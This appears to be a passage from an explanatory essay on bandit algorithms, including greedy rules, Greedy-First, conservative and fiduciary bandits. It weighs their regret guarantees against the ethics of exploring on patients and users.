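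In simulations with two arms and 10,000 people, Bastani and colleagues found that the greedy rule had lower regret than the standard exploring algorithms when covariate diversity held. When they added a constant to each arm's formula, which lets one arm have a fixed advantage, the greedy rule's regret grew in proportion to the number of people. It still succeeded in many individual runs, so they designed Greedy-First, an algorithm that follows the greedy rule while checking whether every arm is receiving enough varied people. It switches to an ordinary exploring algorithm only if some arm is not. In two sets of 1,000 simulated problems without covariate diversity, it switched only 69 times in one set and 139 times in the other.

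Greedy-First can't avoid exploration when an arm is worse for everyone. Such an arm should receive fewer and fewer people, which triggers the switch to exploration. The hospital then has to decide whether to test the arm or abandon it.

### How small the differences can be

Kannan and colleagues asked whether slight differences between people are enough for the greedy rule to learn well. In their model, an adversary chooses people's characteristics to make the algorithm fail, and then each number shifts by a small random amount with standard deviation *σ*. If a single formula determines the expected reward of every option, the greedy rule's regret grows at most in proportion to √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. This condition could hold for a bank choosing one of several loan applicants, because each repayment helps it predict whether other applicants will repay. The guarantee weakens as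 people become more alike, and halving *σ* quadruples the limit on regret.

Two unrelated drugs need separate formulas, and the greedy rule needs some starting data on each. Kannan and colleagues prove that with too little starting data, the rule can settle on one option for nearly everyone, even though the other is better for a constant fraction of people. The amount their guarantee requires does not grow with the number of people to be treated, but halving *σ* multiplies it by about 4,000. They also prove a much lower minimum, so the real requirement may be modest. Unless earlier records exist, collecting this data means exploring on some patients.

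Raghavan and colleagues lowered the limit on regret to about *T*^(1/3) for a single shared formula whose weights come from a known probability distribution. With a million people, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(1/3) is 100, although both guarantees also include other factors. They show that a greedy rule that updates its estimates in batches does nearly as well as any other algorithm could on the same problem.

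The proof uses the fact that, under a linear formula, results for some people can substitute for results for others. If two people are alike except that one is 40 and the other is 60, the average of their results has the same expected value as the result of a similar person aged 50. In this way, results from a batch of sufficiently varied people can reproduce what any other algorithm would have learned from one person. The greedy rule needs more people to learn the same amount, but it uses all the data so far to choose the option with the best estimated result for each person.

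Slight variation in every characteristic of the options also nearly removes the harm that a majority can do to a minority. In the example of the two bridges, a trip over one bridge gave no information about the other. With this variation, each trip gives some information about the whole formula. The greedy rule's regret for the minority is then close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve with either everyone's data or only the minority's.

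The table sets out what each result requires, leaving out logarithmic factors in the last three rows.

| | Formula for rewards | Other main conditions | Regret grows at most like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Separate for each of two arms | Covariate diversity, so no fixed advantage | log *T* |
| Kannan and colleagues | Shared | Small random differences | √*T* |
| Kannan and colleagues | Separate for each arm | Small random differences and starting data on every arm | √*T* |
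| Raghavan and colleagues | Shared | Small random differences, known distribution of weights, updates in batches | *T*^(1/3) |

All these results assume that a simple formula is correct. In the blood-test example, the doctors inferred how high scorers would respond to A before giving it to any of them. If A helped nobody, that inference would be wrong, though the doctors would find out once they gave A to high scorers. There is some evidence that the greedy rule also does well in cases the theory doesn't cover. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which the rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

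### When there are very many arms

The greedy rule can also do well when people are all alike, if there are enough options. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study problems with at least √*T* arms, where *T* is the number of people, so 10,000 people would mean at least 100 arms. Their rule picks about √*T* arms at random, tries each once, and then always chooses the one with the best average.

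Suppose the 100 arms have success rates that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Give an arm one point for each success and take away nine for each failure. Its total stays above zero as long as its average stays above 90%. If its true success rate *μ* is more than 90%, the chance that the total never falls to zero is the average number of points per person:

$$\mu - 9(1-\mu)$$

An arm that works 95% of the time has a 50% chance of keeping its average above 90% forever. Averaged over all possible success rates, the chance is 5%. The chance that at least one arm stays above 90% is about 10% with two arms, but over 99% with 100 arms. If at least one does, the greedy rule can't settle on an arm that works less than 90% of the time, because that arm's average would eventually fall below 90% and the rule would switch. The rule may drop several excellent arms after bad luck, but others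 are left.

For outcomes scored as successes or failures, Bayati and colleagues prove that this rule's regret grows like √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better. UCB does worse because it keeps returning to mediocre arms. For other kinds of outcomes, the guarantee is weaker, but the greedy rule still did best in their simulations. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* gives similar results for a continuous range of options.

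Even this greedy rule begins by exploring. Once the first arm has succeeded, its expected success rate is two thirds, while an untested arm's is one half, so trying the untested arm gives the next person a lower chance of success. A rule that never did this would stay with the first arm until its failures outnumbered its successes, then move to another. On average, it would settle on an arm that succeeds about 81% of the time. Trying all 100 arms once gives 100 people an average success rate of 50%, but it almost always raises the eventual rate above 90%.

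The method suits websites better than medicine. Stanford HAI's *When “Greedy” Is Good* (2021) describes online experiments in which a company might have 10,000 options and could do well by testing only 100. Testing so few works only if a sizable fraction of the options are close to the best. If one of 10,000 chemical compounds cures a disease, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

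### Guaranteeing each person at least the default

A designer can allow exploration but limit how much each person loses by it. Bahar and colleagues call their approach "fiduciary", after the legal duty to act in a client's interest. They accept that the strict form of this duty would allow only the greedy rule, and that it may be impossible to relax the duty in banking or health care. Their weaker guarantee is that, given everything the system knows, each person's expected outcome is at least as good as under the default, the option that person would choose without the system.

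The main version applies this test to the lottery that decides a person's option, before the draw. For example, an app might recommend one of three routes, each with a fixed value that a single trip reveals. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second route any from 0 to 20, and the third any from 0 to 10, so their expected values are 15, 10 and 5. The first user takes the default, which turns out to be worth 8.

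The app may now recommend the second route, since 10 is more than 8. It may not simply recommend the third, but it can mix the two. If *p* is the chance of recommending the second route, the guarantee requires

$$10p + 5(1-p) \ge 8$$

so *p* must be at least 60%. With a 60:40 lottery, the next user can expect exactly 8, the same as the default, and the app has a 40% chance of testing the third route.

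The lottery is useful because the second route can subsidise a test of the third only while it still looks good. If the app tried the second route first and found it was worth 8 or less, it could never test the third. A stricter version of the guarantee forbids recommending any option that looks worse than the default, even as part of a lottery, and so rules out the third route altogether. Each limit has a cost:

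| What the app may do | Chance of finding a route better than the default | Average value of the best route found |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only options that look at least as good as the default | 57% | 11.71 |
| Use a lottery that is at least as good as the default | 60% | 11.77 |
| Explore without limits | 65% | 11.84 |

The differences are small here but can be larger. If the default had been worth 12, both limits would have ruled out any further exploration. Bahar and colleagues prove that in the worst cases, where there are about as many options as there are possible values, even the weaker limit can divide users' average reward by a factor that grows with the number of possible values. Moving from the lottery version to the stricter one can divide it by a similar factor again. But when all the options have the same range and the default looks only slightly better, the lottery version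 achieves at least seven eighths of the best possible average.

In the running example, neither version lets the hospital try the new treatment at first, because 48% is less than 50% and the hospital has no better treatment to mix it with. Suppose the hospital then finds a third treatment that works for 60% of patients, while doctors elsewhere still prescribe the standard one. A lottery with a one-sixth chance of the 60% treatment and a five-sixths chance of the 48% one gives each patient a 50% chance of recovery. This meets the guarantee, but most patients would get the 48% treatment when the hospital could have given them the 60% one. The UCB-HARE algorithm uses a similar lottery, but always chooses the safer treatment with probability one half.

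Bahar and colleagues' results also assume that each option's value never varies, so one person's experience is enough to learn it. A hospital would need many results on each treatment, so it would have to include many more people in the lottery.

### Keeping the total close to a baseline

Conservative bandits instead limit the total loss by letting the algorithm explore only while its cumulative performance stays within a set margin of what an existing policy would have achieved. Bastani and colleagues describe two versions from 2016, one by Wu and colleagues for the ordinary bandit problem and one by Kazerouni and colleagues for problems with contexts.

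For example, a hospital might require expected recoveries never to fall more than 1% below what the standard treatment would have produced. If the standard treatment works for 50% of patients, it would have produced 0.5*n* recoveries after *n* patients, so the hospital can lose at most 0.005*n*. The hospital cautiously assumes that the new treatment works for only 40%, so each use loses 0.1 expected recoveries compared with the standard treatment. It can therefore give the new treatment to one patient in 20.

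At that rate, testing the new treatment on 100 patients takes 2,000 patients. If the hospital had given the new treatment to the first 100, the other 1,900 could have benefited from the result. The delay means 190 fewer recoveries if the new treatment is better and the trial shows it. Allowing for the chance that it is worse, the delay reduces the trial's expected gain over 10,000 patients from about 370 recoveries to about 300. A real conservative algorithm could speed up the trial as good results came in, because evidence that the new treatment's recovery rate was above 40% would allow more exploration.

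This limit protects the hospital's overall record but does little for individual patients. The same number of patients get the new treatment, and each still gives up two percentage points, so the limit doesn't resolve the complaint of a patient who objects to being one of the 100. It would be a sensible safeguard against a badly designed algorithm that harmed hundreds of people before anyone noticed.

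### Whether a clean intention is enough

The greedy rule does meet that patient's objection. When differences between people supply the evidence, the hospital gives each patient the treatment it would have chosen if there were no future patients. The objection to giving someone a worse prospect for the sake of others does not apply, because each patient gets the best prospect on the available evidence. Quinn's worry about treating a patient as available for the hospital's purposes does not apply either, because the hospital does not choose the treatment in order to learn from the result.

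The outcomes may be no better, however. In the blood-test example, the expected number of recoveries among the first 100 patients was 40 under the greedy rule, but would have been 50 if the doctors had assigned treatments by coin toss. The doctors could not have known this, because their mistaken beliefs made the greedy choice look better. But anyone who judges policies by what happens to people should count those ten lost recoveries as heavily as ten lost through deliberate exploration. Someone who thinks doctors have a special duty to each patient can reasonably see a difference, since an honest mistake made on the patient's behalf does not break that duty.

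This approach also avoids knowingly inferior choices only if the differences it learns from are real. In Kannan and colleagues' model, the random variation is part of the options themselves and affects the rewards. A hospital could imitate it by adding random errors to patients' blood-test scores before the algorithm saw them. Some patients would then get treatments that suited the false score better than the true one. This would be exploration, and hiding it in the data would make it harder for patients to consent to it.

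Bahar and colleagues' lottery still involves an intention to explore, because the app includes the third route only to learn about it. The app can tell users before the draw that their prospects are as good as the default, but after the draw two in five are on a route with an expected value of 5 when the app knows of one worth 8. Frick's requirement that a policy be justifiable to each person at every stage would count against this, although a user who had knowingly agreed to the lottery would have little to complain about. The stricter version avoids the problem but never tests the third route.

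A greedy rule can also fail a small group without anyone intending it. Bastani and colleagues tested several algorithms on the warfarin records, where only a few patients need a high dose. The greedy rule had the lowest regret, but it gave every patient the dose that looked best, and that was never a high one. The reward counted all mistakes equally, and Bastani and colleagues point out that the greedy rule would have done badly if mistakes about the patients who needed a high dose had counted for more. Greedy-First began to explore because the high dose was going untested. To find the patients who needed that dose, it had to give it to people for whom it looked wrong. Its regret was higher than the greedy rule's over the patients in the dataset, though with enough patients it would eventually have done better.
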